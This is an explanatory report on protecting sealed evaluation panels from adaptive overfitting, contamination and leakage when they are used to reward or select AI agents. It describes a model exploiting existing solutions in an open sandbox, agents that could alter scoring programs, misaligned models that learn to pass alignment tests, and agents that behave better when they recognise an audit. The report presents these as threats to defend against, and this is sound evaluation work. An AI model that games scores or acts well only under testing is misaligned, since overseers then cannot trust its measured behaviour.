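Signed rewards on a sealed panel still release information, so Mittal and Gupta ran their attack against exact scores and four other types of release. The attack used 8,000 queries about 200 items. The table shows the attacker's false progress (progress on the panel minus progress on fresh items), averaged over 20 runs. The threshold of 1.64 is 2Δ.

| Release | False progress | Runs above 1.64 |
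|---|---|---|
| Exact scores from the same panel | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| A fresh subsample for each answer | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One-shot release | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The result for exact scores doesn't contradict the theorem. The formula for Δ gives the same threshold of 1.64 for 8,000 models, a cap of 4.6 and 95% confidence, so the threshold appears to have been calculated for one model per query, as if all 8,000 had been fixed in advance. The attacker chose its models after seeing earlier scores, so it could reach many more than that, and its false progress was about twice the threshold.

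Staying below the threshold is also a weak result, because it means only that the false progress is no larger than the allowance for honest error, which is generous with only 200 items. The 1.37 for fresh subsampling is 30% of the largest possible loss. Real progress on the sealed audit was only about half as large in the test with the agent's own data, although that was a different experiment with a different model.

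Exact scores held up much better against the attack on larger panels. When Mittal and Gupta varied the panel size, the attack crossed the threshold in all 20 runs with up to 800 items and in none with 3,200 or more. It also stayed below the threshold on the full-scale panel, so it succeeded only in a smaller version of the task that the experimenters built to give it a good chance. These tests used only one attack, and a better one might do more damage to a large panel.

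### What the zeros show

Three of the releases stopped the attacker completely, but an operator who uses them to reward a learning agent may find that they give the agent nothing to learn from.

The zeros suggest that this happened. Sampling error makes even an honest agent's progress differ a little between 200 panel items and a set of fresh ones, so an average gap of 0.00 is hard to explain if the attacker changed its model at all. Most likely, it never found an update worth keeping. If each update moved the score by less than the Ladder's step or the rounding unit, every answer would have looked the same, and a one-shot release gives no answers during the search. A learner making real improvements that small would have seen the same thing.

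The comparison is inconclusive because it measured only the attacker's false progress, not what an honest agent could learn from each release. Mittal and Gupta measured learning in a separate experiment, in which a scheduler chose which of 32 families of grid puzzles a model should practise next. Eight of the families had random answers, so practising them was useless. The experimenters ran the same scheduler with several kinds of reward, using 20 random seeds.

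A scheduler rewarded for prediction error did 50.4% of its practice on the random puzzles, where prediction error stays high. With the audit reward, this fell to 21.9%, only slightly below the 25% expected from choosing puzzle families at random. Final accuracy was 37.6% with random choices and 39.1% for a scheduler that was told which puzzles to avoid. The audit reward came between them, so it added less than 1.5 points over random choice. It beat the prediction-error reward by 5 points, but mostly because that reward did worse than random choice. The experiment shows that an audited reward can guide learning a little, but it didn't test whether the Ladder, rounding or a one-shot release would preserve that benefit.

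*Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project, gives better evidence that agents can learn from rewards for signed progress. It trained language-model agents on 1,170 long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged sales database. After every turn, a hidden program compared the agent's files with known correct intermediate results and gave a progress score between 0 and 1. The agent earned 0.25 times the change in this score, which was negative if the score fell, plus 1 if it passed the whole task. As in Mittal and Gupta's design, the changes add up to a total that depends only on the final state. The trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 56% more tasks on the first attempt than its base model on part of the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 3.0, and 150% more on part of version 4.0.

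Those gains reflect the new training tasks as well as the reward, and the progress scores came from the training tasks, not from a sealed panel. But the project also shows why a release that rarely reports a change in score could stop learning. The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task and learns from the differences between their rewards. If all the attempts fail and earn the same reward, it learns nothing from that group. Hu and colleagues calculate that with a 5% chance of success and eight attempts per group, this happens to 66% of groups. Similarly, if each of eight candidates had a 5% chance of clearing a Ladder's step, the agent would see eight identical scores in about two-thirds of groups.

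A reward can satisfy the theory and still fail to help an agent learn. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two telescoping rewards in a grid with a strip of deadly lava and a single opening. One reward was based on the straight-line distance to the goal, the other on the shortest walkable route. Agents learned faster with the route-based reward than with no extra reward, but the straight-line reward brought no clear benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths early in training. Telescoping prevents an agent from collecting extra reward by going in circles, but whether the reward helps the agent learn depends on what the operator measures.

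An operator can test each release by running an honest learner and an attacker under it, with the same number of queries, and measuring the true progress of each on fresh items. The operator needs the learner's result too, because an attacker's lack of progress is not enough to justify choosing one release over another.

### When the reward comes from a Ladder

An operator who wants to limit the leak might calculate the reward from a Ladder's released scores instead of exact ones. The effect can be inferred from the Ladder's rules, but Mittal and Gupta do not prove it.

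Suppose the first model scores 70%, a later one scores 74%, and the last one scores 66%. With exact signed scores, the rewards add up to −4 points. The Ladder releases 70, then 74, and then keeps repeating 74, so the rewards add up to +4. They still telescope, but to the best score minus the first.

Although this scheme also ignores losses, the agent can't exploit it by cycling, because climbing back to 74% doesn't set a new record. However, the agent has earned its 4 points for a model from the middle of the run, and the last model is four points worse than the first. To get the improvement it rewarded, the operator must save the highest-scoring model and deploy that one.

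Rewarding the agent for its best model is often reasonable. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) makes the same point about training different machine-learning models, where the goal is the best performance, not the sum over training steps. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues developed a learning method for this goal in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They had drug discovery in mind, since a chemist needs one good molecule, however many bad ones came before it.

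The agent also has no reason to avoid a decline after it sets a record. It could damage itself and then spend its remaining submissions trying to recover. Restoring the version that set the record after a long decline would prevent this, much as SEAL restores the incumbent after a rejection.

### Rewarding the agent or selecting finished models

An operator can avoid rewarding the agent by training several models without the panel and using the panel only to choose among them. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that choosing among models with a test optimizes against the test much less than training on it does. His example is a test for alignment, meaning whether an AI system has the goals its developers intended.

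Suppose developers have many training ideas, and only 10% of them produce an aligned model. 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a certain test, but a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. If the training objective penalizes failing the test, training will probably make that change. Nearly every model then passes, so a passing model still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

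Suppose the developers train models without using the test, then discard the ones that fail it. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so half of the models that pass are aligned. The test keeps its value because training did not push the models towards passing it.

The margins in the running example support the same conclusion about luck on the hidden items. The margin is 2.8 points if the operator selects among 50 finished models that no panel result has influenced, and 20.7 if the agent receives 50 exact scores as rewards. But MacDermott's argument also covers misaligned models that learn to pass, which no margin can account for. Such a model may pass every test item anyone could draw from Q, in which case its overfit gap is zero. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge the same limit in their reward, which can't certify that the audit distribution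 captures everything the operator cares about.

The 50% figure assumes that developers choose candidates independently of the test results. MacDermott concedes that they usually use earlier validation scores to decide what to try next, which makes the process more like training. He thinks it is still much closer to random search than to gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to improve its objective. He also notes that the benefit depends on the test. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, selection raises the chance of alignment only to about 2%.

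*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott's post, objects that the training ideas are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently, since similar people devised them with similar methods. The effect can be large. Suppose either 20% of the ideas work or none do, with equal probability. On average, 10% still work, but if none do, the developers will keep testing until a misaligned model passes. The chance that their chosen model is aligned then falls from 50% to about 35%.

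The reply also argues that training on a test can be the better choice. How likely a passing model is to be aligned depends on the share of models that were aligned before the test and on how well the test separates them from the rest. Training on the test usually makes it worse at separating them, but may raise the share that are aligned. If that share rose from 10% to 60%, then 60% of passing models would be aligned even if every model passed, compared with 50% under selection. This could happen if early training shapes a model's goals before the model is capable enough to fake the answers. Selection is also expensive, because only 18% of models pass in MacDermott's example, so developers need between five and six full training runs on average to find one.

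Both sides agree that a test loses value as a measurement when developers train on it. They disagree about how often the improvement in the models is worth that loss, and neither gives experimental evidence. For an operator with a single panel, I find the case for selection stronger, because the operator needs the panel to measure progress and can usually train on development data that test the same skills.

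Selection also loses its advantage if the operator repeats it over many generations. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats repeated testing as evolution, in which the models that pass influence the data or design of the next generation. Models that only appear aligned then survive alongside aligned ones, and can pass on whatever helped them through the test. A gate is similar because every accepted change becomes the starting point for later ones.

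Chen and colleagues' automated researchers are an intermediate case. They used benchmark scores to search for better training methods, so their candidate methods depended on the results. According to Anthropic, the best methods also reduced the targeted failures on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn behavioural audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The search therefore found more than tricks for the scored benchmarks. But those checks also measure behaviour under test, so they might not detect a model that had learned to behave well only when tested.

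## Closing the other routes to the audit data and replacing a used panel

The margins for gates, Ladders and rewards depend on the agent learning about the panel only from the messages the operator counts. If the agent can open a file that contains the answers, neither a 50-bit budget nor a larger panel helps. The operator therefore has to find and close every other route.

### Files and network access

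An agent that writes software usually works in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with its own files. The sandbox may accidentally contain the answers. Many programming benchmarks take their tasks from real fixes to public software, so the fix may still be in the project's version history or on the internet.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an open sandbox with an isolated one on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of such repairs. The isolated sandbox had no later history and no outbound connections. The language model Qwen3.8-27B solved 65% of 60 trials in the open sandbox and 50% in the isolated one. This nine-trial difference could be luck, but an audit also found that the model had used existing solutions or the grading tests in 19 of the open trials and none of the isolated ones.

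Liu and colleagues dropped a few tasks from a related benchmark because isolation made them impossible to grade. They applied the same isolation during training, where an open route would have let the model earn reward by finding answers instead of solving tasks. Before the agent starts, an operator can check a sandbox by trying to reach the panel from inside.

An agent that could read or change the scoring program could raise its score without doing better work, so the operator should protect that program as carefully as the answers, preferably by running it on a separate machine.

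### Items the model has already seen

A sandbox can't remove what a model learned in pretraining. *Contamination* is the presence of test material in training data, and *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes several forms of it. The model may have seen the item itself, a paraphrase, the document behind it or a later discussion of the benchmark. A model can memorise an item without using it to answer. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites experiments in which models used memorised items more often when the models were larger or the items were repeated more.

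An operator who has the training data can search it for long runs of words that also appear in the panel. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project in which 175 of 450 logic questions shared a 13-word sequence with the training pool. The original script checked the other sources but skipped this one because the developers assumed only the evaluation used it. Removing the shared questions changed the scores of the model versions by 0.7 to 22.2 points, so no single correction would have made the scores comparable.

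Word matching misses paraphrases and translations. *IronLLM* (2026) adds a search for training examples with a similar meaning, and counts an example as a match only if it also contains the same request as the test item.

If the training data are secret, the operator has weaker options. *BenchMarker* (2026) searches the web for each item and assumes that at least one model has trained on any item it finds. Searching for items from a sealed panel is risky because it sends them to an outside company.

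Another test uses the order of the items. The operator shuffles the panel before storing it, then compares the probability the model gives the stored order with those it gives 99 other random orders. A model that has never seen the file would rank the stored order first only 1% of the time. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can miss items that the model saw separately. Tests that look for signs that the model remembers single items are less reliable. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), these signs can be weak in modern models and sensitive to small changes in wording.

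Comparing scores on public and hidden items is easy, but the result can be hard to interpret. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, found that 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on its 30 public items than on its 112 hidden ones. This doesn't rule out an advantage from having seen the public items, because those items may have been harder to begin with. *AusClinBench* says that a real contamination test would need a published hash of the hidden set (a short code computed from its contents) or a canary string (a unique random text placed in the test files). A model that can reproduce the canary string has probably seen the files.

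The safest panel consists of tasks written after the model's training ended. Drawing tasks at random from an older pool is less safe. Suppose a model passes 60% of new tasks but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the pool. It will pass about 64% of the pool, and a random panel will measure that rate accurately. The overfit gap will be zero, but the score will overstate the model's performance on new tasks by about four points.

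The agent can also bring in contamination by building its submission from a downloaded model or dataset. It is hard to tell from a component's name what went into it. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, studied a similar problem in agents that predict hospital deaths and must not use information recorded after the time of prediction. A filter based on input names failed. Their verifier instead traces each input to its sources and rejects it if any source dates from after the time of prediction. It also rejects constructed inputs with no declared origin. An operator could apply the same rule to pretrained components, with the cutoff set at the date when anyone outside the sealed system could first have seen the panel.

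### Error messages, timing and staff

When a program crashes on a hidden task, the error message may include text from the task. The operator can return the same message for every crash and let the agent debug on development data. If the agent needs free-text advice from someone who has seen the results, the operator can filter the advice and also restrict what the adviser sees. In Bhutani and colleagues' system, the adviser sees only the lines each change added, up to 2,500 characters per change, and must answer with general categories of mechanism.

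The time a result takes can also reveal information, for example if the scorer stops at the first failure. Suppose an agent in the running example receives 50 one-bit answers and can distinguish 16 waiting times for each. Each wait can reveal up to four more bits, so the maximum total rises from 50 bits to 250 and the margin from 6.2 points to 13.3. The operator can prevent this by running every task and releasing each result at a fixed time.

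Staff are harder to control, because an engineer who has read the failed tasks can pass what they learned to the agent through new training data. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, says in its testing policy that its evaluations are not a development tool and that companies should not expect repeated rounds of optimisation based on its feedback.

Somebody still has to read the failures, because some of them come from faulty tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI revised its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. An operator can let one group inspect the panel and bar that group from choosing training data. Bao and colleagues also keep one part of their data for audit feedback while the agent is still changing, and another for a single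 score after they freeze the agent. Staff could use the first part to find most faults in the scorer.

### When the agent recognises the test

An agent with no access to the panel may still notice that a task looks like a test and take more care with it. The panel then measures how the agent behaves when tested, which may differ from how it behaves at work. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, gives a formula for the effect. If p is the true failure rate, d the share of audit items the agent recognises, and ε the proportion by which it reduces failures on those items, then

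audit failure rate = p(1 − dε)

With a true failure rate of 10%, half the items recognised and failures cut by 80% on those, the result is

0.10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.06

The audit gives a failure rate of 6%, which is wrong, and adding tasks would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. With 5,000 tasks, the operator would be 95% confident that the failure rate lies between 4.1% and 7.9%, but the true rate is outside that range.

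A system that recognises audit items can turn a clear fail into a likely pass. deVadoss considers an audit of 400 items meant to approve only systems that fail less than 5% of the time, which allows at most 11 failures. A system that fails 6% of the time would pass this audit 0.2% of the time if it recognised none of the items. If it recognises half the items and cuts failures by 60% on those, it passes 8.7% of the time, and if it recognises all of them, 74.3%. These calculations don't show how often real agents recognise tests.

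### Committing to a random sample in advance

The remedy that deVadoss proposes is to audit real cases and keep secret which ones will count. For example, an auditor might check 400 of the next 10,000 cases:

1. Before any cases arrive, the auditor picks 400 positions at random from 1 to 10,000.
2. The auditor computes a short code from this list and a secret random number, and publishes only the code. Nobody can work out the list from the code, and the auditor can't later produce a different list that matches it.
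3. The system handles all 10,000 cases in the usual way.
4. Afterwards, the auditor scores the 400 selected cases.
5. The auditor publishes the list and the secret number, so that anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the selection didn't change.

During step 3, nothing distinguishes the selected cases from the others, so the system can't save its best behaviour for the audit. The failure rate in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the rate in use. The published code also prevents the auditor from choosing convenient cases after seeing the results.

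The scheme requires someone who can judge the outcome of a case after the fact, which is easier for a program with automatic checks than for advice whose consequences nobody records. The system must not be able to see the scoring while it works. The scorer must also be independent of the company that runs the system, since a company that controls the scoring can falsify the result. deVadoss has no statistical solution to that problem, or to systems that change which cases they receive.

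The audit also begins only once the system is in use, so a system with a 10% failure rate will fail about 1,000 of the 10,000 cases. Two versions of the system handle different cases, so the operator cannot compare them as precisely as on the same tasks. The auditor also needs very large samples to assess small groups. For a group that makes up 1% of cases, deVadoss calculates that it would take a sample of about 31,200 to include the required 312 cases. All of his evidence is synthetic, and he proposes a trial with a real software agent next.

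No amount of testing before deployment can fully replace such fresh outcomes. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) simulated 272 pairs of deployments. The two deployments in each pair had identical audit records, but one was safe and the other harmful, so any rule that uses only the record has to treat both alike. A monitor that observed outcomes after deployment distinguished the two in every pair with 20,000 observations. It became reliable within that number in only four of 18 harder conditions, which had rarer groups, smaller differences or missing outcomes.

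An agent in training has no real cases yet, but an operator could approximate the scheme by mixing panel tasks with development tasks in the same format and counting only the panel tasks, provided the agent doesn't already recognize the development tasks.

### Replacing a used panel

Once the agent has used up the release budget, the operator needs a new panel to keep measuring progress. The current model exists before the operator draws that panel, so its first score on 5,000 new tasks has a margin of error of 1.9 points, regardless of how much the agent learned from the old tasks. The message count then restarts from zero. Each replacement requires a full set of new tasks, and the release design determines how many.

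The old panel can become development data. The agent receives the tasks, the answers and full transcripts of its failures, which gives it the detailed diagnosis the operator had withheld. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) suggests a similar schedule for public benchmarks, whose developers could publish the items after an embargo of, say, one evaluation cycle.

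The new panel must not contain close copies of the old tasks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that adding new items doesn't prevent contamination if those items are predictable. If 20 tasks come from one software project, the operator should put the whole project in either the old panel or the new one. People who write tasks after seeing a model can also choose tasks that favour or handicap it. The paper therefore proposes that the test's creators publish hashes of the questions and answers in advance, test all models at the same time, and then discard the items.

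*LLM Olympiad* (2026) recommends a similar event in which the tasks are sealed, submissions are frozen, every entrant is tested with the same program, and the material is published afterward. It argues that none of these measures is enough alone. For instance, if the tasks are sealed but entrants are tested with different programs, they can still choose settings that favor their model.

Replacing a panel takes much less work when a program can generate the tasks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a discussion on the competition site AIcrowd, the organisers of a contest on small neural networks say they will rerun selected entries on networks generated from unused secret seeds. They will use enough networks to separate entries that perform almost equally well, and only these results will decide the prizes.

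### Comparing scores across panels

A new panel may be harder than the old one even if the operator writes it carefully, as happened with the new ImageNet images, on which models scored 11 to 14 points lower. The simplest solution is to collect 10,000 tasks at the start, split them at random and keep half sealed for later. The two panels then differ only by chance. A fixed model that passes 70% of tasks will have scores on the two panels within 1.8 points of each other 95% of the time.

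If the operator writes the new tasks later, it can estimate the difference in difficulty by running a few older models on both panels, provided that nobody used the old panel to develop or select those models. If they score 4 points lower on the new panel, and the agent's latest model falls from 76% to 69%, then harder tasks account for about 4 of the 7 points, and overfitting or chance for the other 3. The agent's own earlier versions are poorly suited to this comparison because their scores on the old panel may be inflated too.

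Exam boards often repeat some old questions in a new exam and use the results on those questions to put both exams on one scale. If an operator did this with an adaptive agent, whatever the old results had revealed about the shared tasks would carry over to the new panel. The operator could avoid this by linking the panels with reserved tasks that had never contributed to a released score.

### Limiting how often each item appears

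Computerised adaptive tests for people choose each question based on earlier answers. Without a limit, they would give a few especially informative questions to almost everyone, and test takers would pass those questions on. Testing organisations therefore limit how often each question is used. In the Sympson-Hetter method, the computer selects the best question but gives it only with a certain probability, and otherwise moves to the next best. Organisations use simulations to set these probabilities so that no question reaches more than a chosen share of test takers, such as 20%.

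An operator could score each submission on 1,000 tasks from a pool of 5,000 and retire any task after ten uses. Fifty submissions would use each task ten times on average. Retired tasks would become development data, and new tasks would gradually replace them. But the older tasks have already influenced the agent, so a partly renewed panel doesn't restore the 1.9-point margin.

Exposure control counts how often a task appears, not how much each result reveals, so the operator still needs a release budget. The method doesn't help when every submission runs on the whole panel, because every task has the same exposure. If the choice of tasks depends on earlier results, the operator must correct the scores for task difficulty.

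### How Kaggle, ARC Prize and FrontierMath divide their items

All three keep some items open and others hidden, but they use the hidden items differently.

| Test | Open items | Hidden items in regular use | Items held back further | What entrants receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Kaggle contest | Training data | Public test set | Private test set | A public score during the contest, the private score at the end |
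| ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-2 contest | 1,000 training and 120 evaluation tasks | 120 semi-private tasks | 120 private tasks | Semi-private standings during the contest, private scores after they publish their code |
| ARC Prize Verified | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks | Private tasks, kept for contests | A published score from a single run |
| FrontierMath v2 | 12 problems | 326 problems | Some problems or solutions that OpenAI can't see | A published score |

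The task counts for ARC-AGI-2 come from eWeek, which reports that the designers matched the three evaluation sets so that scores are comparable. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, the semi-private set determines the standings during the 2026 contest, and the private set determines the winners. Entrants have no internet access during evaluation and must publish their solutions before they receive official private scores, so they can't use those scores to revise their submissions.

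For its Verified leaderboard, ARC Prize tests commercial models by sending semi-private tasks to the companies' servers. It requires the companies to agree not to keep any data, and it turns off web search so the model can't leak tasks online. It still expects some leakage over time, so it calls the set "semi-private" and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. Developers can overfit to the public tasks more easily, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. It may also just mean that models are approaching full marks on both sets. Before accepting outside submissions on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize requires the two scores to be within 3 points of each other. This is strict for sets of 120 tasks, because a model with a true success rate of 50% on both sets would meet the requirement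 only about a third of the time if results on separate tasks were independent.

Some companies have more access to FrontierMath's hidden problems than others. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 original problems and has the solutions to all but 50, for which it receives only the problem statements. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

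Results on the harder Tier 4 provide a small check on whether this access matters. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* post reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version, while Epoch withheld 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them among the withheld 20. The model therefore did no better on the problems OpenAI had, though eight solutions are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

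Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 problems that nobody had solved when they built the test, so there is no answer key to leak. A program checks each proposed proof. Related published results can still help a model, and the test gives a developer little to learn from. Of the five AI systems they evaluated, one solved 3% of the problems and the others solved none.
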